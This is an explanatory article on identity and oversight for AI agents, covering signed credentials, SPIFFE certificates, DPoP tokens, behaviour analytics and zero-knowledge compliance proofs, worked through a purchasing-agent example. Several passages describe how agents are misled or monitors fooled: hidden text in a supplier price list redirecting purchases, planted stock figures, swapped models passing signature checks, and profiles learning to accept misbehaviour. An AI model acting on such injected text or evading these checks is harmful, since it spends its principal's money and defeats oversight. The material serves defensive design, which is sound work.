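# Agent identity and behavioural profiling: cryptographic identifiers, behaviour analytics and zero-knowledge compliance proofs for AI agents

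## The basic ideas: credentials, behaviour analytics and zero-knowledge proofs

An AI agent is a software system that uses an AI model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, such as sending email, querying databases or placing orders. It acts for a person or organisation, called its principal, often inside systems that belong to somebody else. The owners of those systems have to decide whether to let the agent in, and afterwards they may have to find out what it did. Cryptographic credentials help them identify the agent. User and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA), a branch of security monitoring, compares what the agent does with what it usually does. Zero-knowledge proofs let the agent's operator show that the agent kept to a rule without handing over the records. All these techniques are older than AI agents, but engineers have only recently begun to combine them, in designs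 such as AAGATE, which uses all three.

For example, a company might run a purchasing agent that reads stock levels and staff requests, picks a supplier and places the order online. The agent may place at most 200 orders a day, spend at most €500 on each order and €20,000 a day in total, and buy only from 40 approved suppliers. The daily spending limit allows only 40 orders at €500 each, or 200 orders averaging at most €100.

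Suppose an invoice arrives for €480 of toner that nobody remembers ordering. The company looks up the order and finds that it was placed from its head buyer's account. She gave the agent her password when she set it up, so the company can't tell from the record whether the order came from her, the agent or somebody else who got hold of the password.

### Shared passwords and long-lived keys

*Back to the Future*, a post of 27 August 2026 by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that early users of agents are reviving bad habits that identity specialists have fought for decades. One is sharing credentials, the data that a party presents to prove who it is or what it may do. People give agents their private and work logins because that is the easy way to get them working. Nobody can then tell the agent's actions from the person's.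 This does most harm where a business needs non-repudiation, meaning that a party cannot credibly deny a transaction afterwards. The post's examples are payments and health records. Running an agent on an employee's laptop under the employee's own account has much the same effect, even if no password is shared.

The other habit is using keys that stay valid for months or years. An API key is a string of characters that a program sends with each request to an online service. Any person or program with a copy can use it, so it proves nothing about the sender. It also commonly gives access to the whole service rather than only the part an agent needs. Developers leave such keys in configuration files and logs, where others find them. Fisher and Galluzzo add that many agents exist only briefly, but the teams that deploy them do not always give them equally short-lived credentials.

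The proposed remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to tie these to the user or system that operates it. Inside a company, established protocols such as SPIFFE and OAuth 2.0 already provide much of what this requires. It is harder for consumer services, since a shop has little control over the agents its customers use and may not be able to tell an agent from a customer. NIST does not regard human approval of each step as a solution either, because people who face a stream of requests learn to click "allow" without reading, and such approvals establish very little about who is responsible.

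The post draws on public comments and conversations with industry, and it gives no figures. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), submitted to the same institute, describes cases that members of a working group have seen in practice. Private equity firms let assistants log in as partners to review merger documents. Insurers have agents that decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. Members also found tokens stored for agents that lasted four months, although the group wants most tokens to expire within minutes. The reports are anonymous and outsiders can't check them, but these practices are plausible because they take the least work.

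It is uncertain how common this is. *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), a press release from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, reports an online survey of 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. It found that 68% said their organisation could not clearly distinguish what agents did from what people did, 43% used shared service accounts for agents and 31% let agents work under a human user's identity. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* adds, from the same survey, that 36% gave an agent a dedicated identity. The release concludes that most agents borrow identities, but the survey doesn't show this, because it counted organisations that use a method somewhere, and one organisation may use several. Aembit, a company that sells identity management for agents, paid for the survey and helped to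 write the questions. In another survey, which the Cloud Security Alliance ran with the vendor Strata, 44% used or planned to use static API keys for agents, and only 28% could reliably trace an agent's actions to a human or system across all their environments. The two surveys are decent evidence that the problem is widespread but poor evidence of its exact size, and both involved companies with something to sell.

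Official advice now also favours individual identities for agents. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries tell developers to give every agent a separate identity with its own keys or certificates. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed up the August post with ten principles. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles treat each agent as an accountable identity and require a record of its actions that the agent cannot alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all ten.

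### Keys, signatures and certificates

Specialists in access control distinguish authentication, authorisation and accountability. Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorisation means deciding that this party may do what it asks. Accountability means that somebody can later trace the action to the party that took it, and to whoever answers for that party. All three fail when an agent uses the head buyer's password. The ordering system mistakes the agent for the buyer, applies her permissions, which may cover contracts of up to €50,000, and records her name in the log.

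Public-key cryptography offers an alternative to secrets that an agent has to hand over. Software generates a matching pair of numbers, a private key *sk* and a public key *pk*. The agent keeps *sk* to itself and anybody may have *pk*, since nobody knows a practical way to work back from *pk* to *sk*. To sign a message *m*, the agent computes

s = Sign(sk, m)

and sends *s* along with the message. The recipient runs Verify(pk, m, s), which for all practical purposes succeeds only if *s* came from the matching private key and the message has not changed since. If somebody turns an order for €480 into one for €4,800 on the way to the supplier, verification fails.

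In practice, the agent signs a hash of the message. A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length (256 bits in the common function SHA-256). The same input always gives the same output, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. A hash can therefore stand in for a long document, because a matching hash shows that the document has not changed.

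A certificate links a public key to a named holder. An issuer signs a statement that *pk* belongs to, say, purchasing agent 1 of this company until Friday, and a supplier that trusts the issuer can check first the certificate and then the agent's signature. When the agent logs in, the supplier's server sends it a fresh random number, the agent signs the number and the server verifies the signature. The private key never crosses the network, and an eavesdropper gains only a signature on a number that the server will not use again. The scheme depends on the issuer, because if it certifies the wrong key, every later check will still pass.

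Most services do not require an agent to log in for every request. They give it a token, a short piece of data that it shows with later requests. Designers can choose between two kinds of token. *RFC 6750*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a bearer token as one that anyone who possesses it can use, without proving possession of a cryptographic key. A proof-of-possession token, for which IETF's *RFC 8747* records the older name "holder-of-key", identifies a public key, and the agent must show with a signature that it has the matching private key. A thief who copies this kind of token from a log file but has no access to the private key cannot use it.

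NIST recommends one protocol of this kind, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), as a defence against many forms of token theft. It does not stop every attack. An intruder who controls the machine that holds the key can use it to sign anything, and an attacker who can mislead the agent does not need to steal a token or key.

The agencies' guidance includes a scenario, invented for teaching, that is close to the purchasing agent example. A company lets an agent approve purchases and gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The company is slow to notice because the trusted agent carried out each step under its own identity, so the logs look legitimate. The attacker doesn't need to break a signature, since a valid signature shows which key signed the order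 but not whether somebody had tampered with what the agent was reading.

### Behaviour analytics

UEBA is meant for cases like this, in which the credentials are valid but something is still wrong. According to IBM's *What is user behavior analytics (UBA)?*, the original UBA tools tracked human users on a company's network to catch insiders who abused their access and outsiders who had stolen a password. In 2015 the research firm Gartner defined the broader term UEBA, which adds non-human entities such as applications and devices. How much this changed is open to dispute. IBM quotes Anton Chuvakin, a former Gartner analyst, who regards the two terms as roughly synonymous and considers the "U" (user) essential and the "E" (entity) optional. Anyone buying a UEBA product to monitor agents would do well to ask how much of it the vendor designed for people.

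Behaviour analytics software first collects records, such as sign-ins, access logs and data transfers. It uses these to build a behaviour profile, a statistical description of what is usual for one user, machine or agent, or for a group of similar ones. It then compares new activity with the profile and computes an anomaly score, which measures how far the activity departs from the profile.

A very simple score counts standard deviations. Say the purchasing agent has placed 120 orders a day on average, with a standard deviation of 15, and one day it places 180. The score is

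z = (180 − 120) / 15 = 4

which is far outside the usual range. Yet if the orders average €110 they come to €19,800, and the agent has broken no rule. Real products weigh many measurements at once, among them time, location, device, frequency and the behaviour of peers. Many of them also keep a running risk score, as IBM explains: each oddity adds to the total, serious ones add more, and the security team hears about it when the total passes a threshold. One late-night order would then raise no alarm, while a week of small oddities might.

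Microsoft's *What is user and entity behavior analytics (UEBA)?* cautions that an anomaly does not by itself indicate malice. The 180 orders may be restocking after a holiday. Missed misbehaviour is harder to spot than a false alarm, because the software can learn to accept misbehaviour that happens often enough. IBM gives the example of a vendor that simulates the same break-in at every sales demonstration, until its own tool treats the break-in as normal and stops reporting it. Similarly, if a purchasing agent has placed pointless orders since its first week, those orders are part of its profile, and the software may not flag new ones. Both companies sell these tools, and their pages explain how the tools work but give no detection or false-alarm rates.

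Behaviour analytics also depends on identity. The OpenID Foundation group points out that anomaly detection assumes each credential belongs to one actor with fairly consistent habits. If the head buyer places six orders in office hours and the agent places 120 around the clock, all under her account, the software builds a profile that fits neither of them. An intruder who uses her stolen password to order at three in the morning then looks normal. Sharing the login therefore makes the agent hard to monitor and the buyer harder to protect than before.

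### Zero-knowledge proofs

A profile describes an agent's habits, but an outsider may care more about whether the agent followed the rules. Suppose the company's insurer wants assurance that the purchasing agent stayed within its limits yesterday. The company could send the agent's action log, which records its tool calls and their results, but the log would reveal what the company buys, from whom and at what price. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The Wilson Center's *Don't Trust When You Can Verify*, a primer for policymakers, traces the idea to a 1985 MIT paper and illustrates it with the children's book *Where's Waldo?*, where readers look for one small figure in a crowded picture.

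You have found Waldo and your friend doubts it. You lay a large sheet of cardboard over the page, with a small hole exactly where Waldo stands. Your friend sees Waldo through the hole and nothing else. The proof has three properties, which cryptographers require of every zero-knowledge proof:

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier. You know where Waldo is, so you can place the hole.
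- Soundness: if the statement is false, a cheating prover cannot convince the verifier. Without knowing where Waldo is, you cannot place the hole over him.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Your friend still has no idea where on the page to look.

The example makes the prover's task look a little easier than it is. The cardboard has to be much bigger than the page, or its position reveals where Waldo is. Your friend also has to be sure that the right page is underneath, since otherwise you could cut a Waldo out of another book and hold it behind the hole.

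Soundness in real systems is also probabilistic. In some protocols the verifier poses a random challenge that a cheating prover can pass half the time. After 20 independent challenges, the chance of passing them all is (1/2)^20, about one in a million, and designers choose parameters that make it far smaller. These proofs are interactive, so the prover must repeat the exchange with each new verifier. A non-interactive proof is a single piece of data that anybody can check later, which suits an insurer or auditor reviewing the orders months afterwards.

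For the purchasing agent, the company first publishes a commitment, a short value *C* that fixes the day's log without revealing it. It can compute *C* as a hash of the log together with a random number, which prevents outsiders from testing guesses about the contents. The company then proves that it knows a log that matches *C*, with *n* orders of amounts a₁, …, aₙ, such that

n ≤ 200, every aᵢ ≤ €500, a₁ + … + aₙ ≤ €20,000

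and every supplier is on the approved list. The insurer checks the proof against *C* and sees no order, price or name. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) lists this sort of verifiable compliance with a policy among the uses of zero-knowledge proofs for agents.

A more serious version of the wrong-page problem is that the log may be incomplete. The commitment stops the company from changing the log afterwards, but the proof covers only what the log contained when the company committed to it. If the agent placed an order that was never logged, the proof still verifies.

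### Who acted, whether it was usual, and whether it kept to the rule

Credentials show who acted, behaviour analytics shows whether the action was usual, and zero-knowledge proofs show whether it followed the rule. The same order can pass one of these checks and fail another. The table applies these checks to four incidents, assuming complete logs and a behaviour profile that covers only the number, size and timing of orders.

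| Incident | Did the purchasing agent act? | Was it usual? | Did it keep to the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief with a copied bearer token places ten ordinary orders with approved suppliers | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent places 180 orders worth €19,800 | Yes | No | Yes |
| The agent places a routine €60 order with a firm that is not on the list | Yes | Yes | No |
| An attacker plants false stock figures, and the agent buys €480 of unneeded toner from an approved supplier | Yes | Yes | Yes |

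A token that requires proof of a key would stop the thief, unless the thief also has the key. A profile that included suppliers would probably flag the €60 order as well. The toner order is harder to catch because the right agent placed it, in the usual way and within its limits, but the company still paid for something it did not need. To catch that, somebody has to compare the order with the actual stock.

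## Choosing what an agent's identifier refers to

The supplier in the earlier example accepts a certificate for purchasing agent 1 of this company until Friday. Before the company issues the certificate, somebody has to decide what "purchasing agent 1" refers to. The name could refer to the AI model alone, the model together with its instructions and tools, an entry in the company's register of agents, one running copy, or a single job such as buying toner. Nobody has to decide this for the head buyer, because she can't be copied or be in several places at once.

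### Five candidates

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and a hash of the files that hold them makes a convenient identifier. Copies of the files have the same hash, while any retraining produces a different one. Agents normally keep their memory outside the model, so new memory doesn't change the hash. If an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of its work and they run on the same model, they have the same identifier, as do the agents of every other company that uses the model. A weight hash is useful for finding where a defective model was running, but a supplier can't use it to determine whose agent is placing an order.

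A configured version adds the instructions and the list of tools. The company can hash these together, so that rewording one instruction or adding one tool produces a new identifier. Identical copies still share an identifier, and a sub-agent gets a different one if its instructions or tools differ from its parent's. A note saved in the agent's memory, such as "always buy from supplier 12", may steer the agent as firmly as an instruction, but if the company counts memory as part of the version, the identifier changes whenever the agent writes a note.

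The deployed agent is what most people would mean by "our purchasing agent". It is an entry in a register, with an owner and a purpose. It keeps its identifier through updates and new memory, much as a car keeps its registration after an engine change. The company can choose to register each copy and sub-agent, or let them all act under the original identifier. If they share an identifier, the company's records won't show which of them did what.

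If an identifier refers to a running instance, every copy and every sub-agent gets its own. The identifier stays the same when the instance gains new memory while running, but an update usually requires a restart and therefore a new identifier. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) describes "workload" identity, which belongs to a process on a particular machine, and notes that one configuration may run as thousands of these processes at once. Other researchers use "instance" to mean a conversation with its history. One process can serve many conversations, and a conversation can continue after the process has ended, so anyone who chooses this option has to specify which meaning they intend.

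Finally, the identifier can belong to the task. Two copies of an agent working on the same toner order share it, and sub-agents either use it too or get identifiers for their own subtasks. Updating the agent or adding to its memory doesn't change the identifier, but the next order gets a new one even if the agent is the same.

### From chat sessions to layered identities

An early proposal came from Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, who chose the instance. They define it by an initial user and a history of interaction, which makes it roughly one chat session. Their reason is that two sessions with the same model can behave quite differently, for example because an attacker has hijacked one of them. An ID in their sense contains an identifier and attributes, such as past incidents or a description of the system. The identifier has two halves,

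system_identifier:instance_identifier

and all instances of a system share the first half.

Chan and colleagues also work through the awkward cases:

- If a user reloads a saved session, they would tentatively keep its identifier, since earlier incidents still help to explain its behaviour.
- If a user regenerates an answer and continues from both versions, each branch gets its own identifier and a link to their common ancestor.
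- If software merges two sessions, the result gets a new identifier with links to both, because the originals can carry on alongside it.
- If the underlying model changes, so does the system half. A fine-tuned system, meaning one that somebody has trained further, gets a new system half with a link to the old one.

These links also connect sub-agents to their parents. In one hypothetical case, an agent starts sub-agents to make scam calls, and the police follow the links back to the agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could trace internet addresses instead, so the links may only save time. Users can also easily avoid the links by manually copying an old conversation into a new session. Attributes can go out of date too. By April 2024, OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the document that described it. Chan and colleagues recommend limited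 experiments, especially where agents make payments or contact people.

*A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI*, which Ken Huang and colleagues published in May 2025, extends the idea to agents that last much longer than a chat. A persistent agent keeps its ID through restarts and changes of state "as long as core attributes and memory persist". That leaves open how much memory an agent can lose before it counts as a new one. Copies and sub-agents get new IDs that record their parent, and a short-lived agent gets a new ID for each execution, even if it runs for only seconds. The ID has five components:

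- The cryptographic anchor is a decentralised identifier (DID), which resolves to public keys and which a company can create without a central identity provider. Key pairs and the agent's network addresses go with it.
- Core attributes include the owner, a hash of the model and software version, the creation and expiry dates, and a status such as active or revoked.
- Capabilities and scope cover what the agent is for, which tools it may use and how it is known to fail. For the purchasing agent, this is where the company would put "buys office supplies".
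- Operational and security details include the protocols the agent supports, the regulations it complies with and the way its owner updates it.
- Verifiable credentials are claims that an issuer has signed and others can check, for instance that purchasing agent 1 started this sub-agent at nine o'clock.

Researchers disagree about whether such an ID stays valid after a model update. Otsuka and colleagues read the framework to mean that any change to the model invalidates the agent's identity. But the framework also lets owners update the document that the DID resolves to, so a company could replace the old hash and keep the identifier. This second reading better fits an ID that is supposed to last through changes of state.

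Otsuka and colleagues distinguish between the model, the configured agent, the running workload and the authority that a principal has delegated to it. They argue that confusing these four things leads to the wrong solution, partly because they last for such different lengths of time. A model stays the same until somebody retrains it, while a workload may exist for seconds.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's identity differently, into four layers. Layer A, the algorithmic fingerprint, contains the model hash, the version and a snapshot of the configuration. Layer B, the behavioural fingerprint, contains measurements such as response time and the share of requests the agent refuses. Layer C contains the DID and keys, and layer D lists the owner and the permissions the agent has for a set period.

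Only the DID serves as the identifier. Formally, an identifier *i* must have a value for every agent, and

i(x₁) ≠ i(x₂) for any two different agents x₁ and x₂.

A model hash fails this condition because agents from the same release share it, so Ramil and colleagues class it as a "partial identifier". But the condition doesn't specify when two running copies are different agents. Each DID derives from a public key, so in practice copies count as separate agents if they have separate keys and can't be told apart if they share one.

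### Permanent or per-task identifiers

In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper from February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity metadata should be fixed or ephemeral, for example dependent on the task. They also ask whether to tie identities to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how to enforce this. They invite comments on these questions without taking a side.

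The main argument for a permanent identifier is that it lets an agent build up a history. Chan and colleagues imagine an agent that malfunctions and starts to spam several online services. Each service can revoke its own API key, but the company running the agent needs a common identifier to see that all the complaints concern the same agent. An agent given a new identifier for every task would start each one without a record.

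Identifiers for single tasks limit what a thief can do. Huang and colleagues give the example of a temporary agent whose pass is valid for 15 minutes, for one job on one copy of a tool. Single-task identifiers can also protect privacy. Chan and colleagues compare long-lived IDs to the cookies that track people across websites, and the purchasing agent's suppliers could similarly pool their records to work out what the company buys. However, single-task identifiers require more administration. At 120 orders a day, the company would issue almost 44,000 identifiers a year.

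A company can use both permanent and temporary identifiers. In the procedure that Huang and colleagues describe, an agent requests a temporary identity or credential for a job, and the issuer checks the agent's permanent DID and the relevant policies. The issuer then supplies one with a narrow scope and an expiry date, which the agent uses only for that job. This looks better for a purchasing agent, provided the company records which temporary identifiers belong to which permanent one. Without that record, nobody could trace a disputed order to the agent that placed it.

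According to Otsuka and colleagues, nobody can enforce the uniqueness of an agent instance without tying its identity to hardware, since copies of an agent are otherwise identical. But an agent whose identity depends on one machine needs a new identity whenever it moves to another.

### A model update and three sub-agents

Suppose the company replaces the purchasing agent's model overnight and restarts the agent with the same instructions, tools and saved notes. Its first job in the morning is to order toner, so it starts three sub-agents to check the stock, compare prices and draft the order. The sub-agents run on the new model, but each has its own instructions and tools. The table shows the identifiers in use at each point, where "instance" means a running process.

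| What the identifier names | Evening before | After the model update | After the sub-agents start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | model-A | model-B | model-B for all four |
| Configured version | buyer-v1 | buyer-v2 | buyer-v2, stock-v1, price-v1, draft-v1 |
| Deployed agent | purchasing-agent-1 | purchasing-agent-1 | purchasing-agent-1 for all four, unless the company registers the sub-agents |
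| Running instance | run-501 | run-502 | run-502, run-503, run-504, run-505 |
| Task | order-8841 | order-8842 | order-8842 for all four, unless subtasks have their own numbers |

The task identifier changes because a new job has begun, and it would have changed even without the update. Under the rules from 2024, the instance row would instead show model-A:501 becoming model-B:501, because a reloaded history keeps its instance half and a new model changes the system half.

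The choice also affects the agent's limits. If the ordering system counts orders per running instance, the four agents may together place 800 orders and spend €80,000 a day, and a restart resets the count to zero. If it counts per task, every order comes with a fresh allowance, so there is no daily limit. If it counts per model, the purchasing agent shares its 200 orders with any other agent in the company that runs on model-B. The limits should therefore belong to the deployed agent, and its sub-agents should draw on the same total.

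The identifier purchasing-agent-1 is too coarse for investigations. If toner orders double after the update, the company will want to separate model-A's orders from model-B's. It can use the deployed agent's identifier for permissions and contracts, and record the other four with each order. Whoever monitors the agent also needs the version, since an update can make the old behaviour profile misleading.

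### Holding the key and being the same agent

Suppose the certificate names buyer-v2, and a supplier receives an order with a valid signature. The supplier can't conclude that buyer-v2 wrote the order, because it has only run Verify(pk, m, s), and none of those three inputs depends on the model or its instructions. If somebody swaps the model and leaves the private key in place, the new agent's signatures still verify. Under Ed25519, a common scheme in which the same key and message always give the same signature, the two agents produce identical signatures on identical orders. The model usually has no part in signing, because the program around it holds the key.

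The company could include a hash *h* of the weights in what the agent signs:

s = Sign(sk, (m, h))

Signing a model's hash *h* proves that somebody with the key claimed to be running that model. A dishonest operator can sign the hash of an approved model while running a cheaper one. According to *AID-1* (Watts, 2026), an individual's draft for the IETF and not a standard, copying evidence about where and how software ran into a signed object likewise proves only that the signer asserted it. Independent evidence could come from attestation, which is signed evidence about the running software, or from a cryptographic proof of which model computed an answer.

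An attacker may not need to replace anything, as with the planted stock figures in the earlier example. Otsuka and colleagues point out that current methods authenticate the "container" of an identity, such as a token or certificate, but not its "content", which includes the model, the instructions and the intent behind the next action. An attacker may also attach a genuine ID to their own agent, which Chan and colleagues call instance spoofing. They suggest binding the ID cryptographically to each output, but a supplier would still have to trust whoever does the binding.

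Ramil and colleagues try to detect a swapped model from its behaviour. The owner doesn't disclose the weights after deployment, so outsiders can't check the running model against the registered hash, but they can compare measurements of the model's behaviour with a baseline. The paper proves that this check catches a swap if at least one monitored measurement moves further from its baseline than a threshold τ. The result follows almost directly from that condition, and Ramil and colleagues acknowledge that it is an open question how many real attacks satisfy it.

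Their worked example uses invented figures. An agent's response time has a baseline of 200 milliseconds and a standard deviation of 15, and the alarm threshold is three standard deviations, or 45 milliseconds, from the baseline. A reading of 280 therefore raises an alarm, and one of 230 does not. A busy server could cause the same alarm, while a purchasing agent with new instructions to favour one supplier might respond as fast as before and raise no alarm.

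## Issuing credentials to agents inside one organisation

The company has named its deployed agent purchasing-agent-1 and now has to get a private key and a certificate to the program that runs it. A key in a configuration file could leak just as API keys do, and a password vault doesn't solve this, because the agent needs another secret to open the vault. Companies usually solve the problem by having the infrastructure identify the agent. The cloud provider confirms which machine the request came from, and the machine's operating system confirms which program sent it.

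SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is an open standard for identities of this kind, and SPIRE is free software that implements it. Both are older than today's AI agents and treat an agent like any other server program.

### From registration to renewal

SPIRE consists of a central server, which signs certificates, and a helper program on every machine. (SPIRE's documentation calls the helper an "agent", although it contains no AI.) The purchasing agent gets its certificate in five steps:

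1. An administrator registers the agent on the server. The entry contains the name to issue, the machines that may receive it, and a list of "selectors", which are facts that a program must match. In Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers (programs packaged with the files they need), the selectors might be the service account "buyer" and the hash of an approved container. Nothing in the entry is secret.
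2. The helper proves which machine it is running on. On a rented cloud machine it can present a document in which the cloud provider has signed the machine's details. On the company's own hardware it can use a key inside a security chip. If the server accepts this attestation, it sends the helper a certificate of its own and the entries for that machine.
3. The agent's program asks the helper for a credential over a connection that exists only within the machine. It presents no password. The helper asks the operating system which process is at the other end, looks up that process's account, container and so on, and compares them with the selectors.
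4. If they all match, the helper hands over a private key and a certificate that the server has signed. By default the certificate lasts an hour.
5. About halfway through that hour, the helper obtains a new key and certificate and passes them to the program, which carries on without a restart.

Anyone who can edit the entries can give any program any name, so an agent must not be able to edit them. SailPoint, which sells identity management, expects businesses to set up separate governance environments in which agents cannot change their own permissions, according to Help Net Security's *In 2027, “the agent did it” stops being an excuse* (2026).

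A SPIRE entry also has no field for the person responsible for the agent. Entrust's *Agentic AI Reference Architecture*, a vendor's checklist, recommends a template for each class of agent, stating its purpose, permissions and conditions for access. It also recommends that the company give each new agent a business owner and a technical owner, and reconfirm both periodically. The purchasing agent's business owner could be the head buyer, and the company would need to record this in its own register.

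### What the certificate contains

A certificate for the purchasing agent might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Name | `spiffe://company.example/purchasing-agent-1` |
| Public key | The *pk* that matches the agent's new private key |
| Validity | 09:00 to 10:00 today |
| Serial number | Different for every certificate |
| Signature | Made with the SPIRE server's signing key |

The first part of the name, company.example, is the trust domain, which covers everything the company's SPIRE server may certify. The certificate doesn't include the €500 limit, the approved suppliers or the AI model.

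The agent now connects to the company's ordering system, which obtained its certificate in the same way. The ordering system sends its certificate and uses its private key to sign data from the current connection. The agent checks both signatures and the certificate's dates. It also checks that the certificate names the ordering system, because the stock database has a valid company certificate too. Then the agent sends its own certificate and signature, and the ordering system runs the same checks. Finally, the ordering system looks up purchasing-agent-1 in its rules and applies the agent's limits.

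Engineers call this exchange mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that protects ordinary web traffic, where usually only the website proves its identity. Mutual TLS works well if the two programs connect directly, but many companies put a load balancer between them to spread requests over several servers. If the agent's TLS connection ends at the load balancer, the ordering system authenticates the load balancer and not the agent.

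SPIRE can issue a signed token for such cases. It contains the agent's name, the intended recipient and an expiry time, by default five minutes after issue. It is a bearer token, so anyone who steals it could use it with that recipient until it expires.

### How long a credential should last

If a credential lasts for a time *L* and a thief steals it at a random moment *t*, it stays valid for *L − t*. The average over all possible moments is

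(1/L) ∫₀ᴸ (L − t) dt = L/2

A key that lasts 90 days therefore gives the thief 45 days on average, and one that lasts an hour gives 30 minutes, which is 2,160 times less. These averages assume the agent uses each credential until it expires. SPIRE replaces a one-hour certificate after about 30 minutes, so the one in use has between 30 and 60 minutes left, and the thief gets 45 minutes on average.

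The purchasing agent may spend €20,000 a day, so 45 days of unnoticed theft could cost up to €900,000. The shorter lifetime doesn't reduce the loss proportionally, because a program can place 200 orders in a few minutes. A thief with 45 minutes could still spend €20,000, or €40,000 if the theft runs past midnight and the limit resets. To reduce the loss further, the company would also need an hourly limit.

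Short lifetimes help most against old copies of a key. Suppose a key that lasts 90 days ends up in a log file at a random point in its lifetime, and somebody finds it a week later. The chance that it still works is 83/90, or about 92%, whereas a one-hour key would have expired.

Short-lived certificates help much less against an intruder who is still on the machine. If the intruder controls the agent's program, the helper will give them a new certificate every half hour, just as it would the agent. The certificate's lifetime only limits how long the intruder can continue after losing access to the machine.

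Renewing every 30 minutes means 17,520 certificates a year for each running copy of the agent, which software can handle. But it also makes the agent dependent on the SPIRE server. If the server is down for an hour, every certificate will have expired and the agent can't log in anywhere. A one-hour certificate lifetime seems a sensible starting point for a purchasing agent, since a delayed toner order does little harm. An agent that controls machinery may need a longer lifetime or a second server.

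### Tying an OAuth token to a key

Many business services accept OAuth 2.0 access tokens rather than SPIFFE certificates. Under the OAuth 2.0 standard, an authorisation server issues these tokens, which let software use part of a service. The agent can log in to the authorisation server with its SPIFFE certificate to get a token, but ordinary OAuth tokens are bearer tokens.

DPoP, the protocol that NIST recommends against token theft, ties the token to a key instead. The IETF published it in 2023 as RFC 9449. When the agent asks for a token, it sends its public key and a signature made with the matching private key. The authorisation server puts a hash of the public key into the token:

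h = SHA-256(pk)

The agent signs a new proof for every request to the ordering system. The proof contains the type of request, the destination address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The ordering system verifies the signature with the public key in the proof, and checks that the hash of this key equals the *h* in the token. It refuses proofs that are too old or made for another address. It can also store the unique numbers so that nobody can use the same proof twice.

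The proof does not cover the contents of the request, so it still verifies if a compromised load balancer changes an order for €480 to one for €4,800. An intruder who briefly controls the agent's program can also prepare proofs with future timestamps and use them later. The ordering system can prevent this by sending a random value that the agent must include in its next proofs.

The August post recommended NIST's draft guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. NIST (2026) finalised them on 15 September, so anyone working from that post will want the final version.

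### WIMSE and AIMS

DPoP ties an access token to a key, but the ordering system behind the load balancer still needs a way to check the agent's own identity. An IETF working group, Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE), is developing one. In its design, an issuer signs a token containing the name and public key of the workload, which here is the agent. The workload sends this identity token with each request and proves that it has the private key, either with a second short token, much like a DPoP proof, or by signing the request and a hash of its contents. Signing the request would expose the altered €4,800 order. The identity token and proof also pass through the load balancer intact, unlike the evidence that mutual TLS provides.

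In its August post, NIST counted WIMSE among the emerging standards that build on SPIFFE and OAuth. A company can experiment with it, but should expect details to change and products to differ.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft submitted to the IETF in March 2026, describes an agent identity management system (AIMS). It treats an AI agent as a workload and explains how existing standards can provide identifiers, credentials, attestation, credential delivery, authentication, authorisation, monitoring and policy. For example, an agent's identifier can be a SPIFFE name, and DPoP or mutual TLS can protect its tokens. The draft defines no new protocol and advises against using static API keys as agent credentials.

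AIMS is most useful as a checklist. A company that has installed only SPIRE has the parts up to authentication but still needs the rest. The draft began as an individual submission, which anybody can make and carries no endorsement from the IETF. Such drafts lapse after six months unless a new version replaces them.

Specialists disagree about whether this gradual approach is enough. In Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, Ryan Galluzzo of NIST reports that more of them favour evolutionary standards than revolutionary ones. One argument for the evolutionary approach is that companies can start now with software they already run.

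### NIST's ten tenets and the gaps in current standards

The ten tenets that Booth and his co-authors published in October describe what the whole identity system should achieve. As Biometric Update summarises them, they cover five broad requirements:

- Each agent has its own identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- Its access is minimal, temporary and revocable.
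- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- What the agent may do is kept separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident record of its actions lies beyond the agent's control.

SPIRE gives an agent a distinct identity and a temporary credential. It doesn't link the agent to the person who launched it, decide how much access the agent needs, or record the agent's orders.

NIST intends the tenets to work together, and gives the example of a "confused deputy" attack, in which an attacker tricks a program into misusing authority that the attacker lacks. Suppose a supplier's price list contains hidden text telling the purchasing agent to buy from a firm that is not on the approved list. The agent may well try, and stopping it takes limited delegation, minimal access, rules that the agent cannot influence, and deterministic access decisions, meaning that the same request always gets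 the same answer. Ordinary code in the ordering system checks the firm against the approved list and refuses the order, so no AI model has to judge the agent's reasons.

Current standards do not yet meet every tenet, and NIST's August post indicates some of the gaps. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, is working on authenticators for consumers' agents that are bound to their users, but this work is at an early stage. Traditional OAuth tokens describe permissions too coarsely for agents. A newer specification, Rich Authorization Requests, allows more specific ones, such as "one order of up to €500 from this supplier". Transaction Tokens, which would carry the limits along a chain of agents, are still in development.

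The post also concedes that there may be no standards for how often an agent should ask its user for permission, or what it may ask for. It mentions that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, lets an agent request more information during a task. The agent could use this feature to ask for the head buyer's password, which would bring back the shared login that the company has just got rid of. The MCP specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way.

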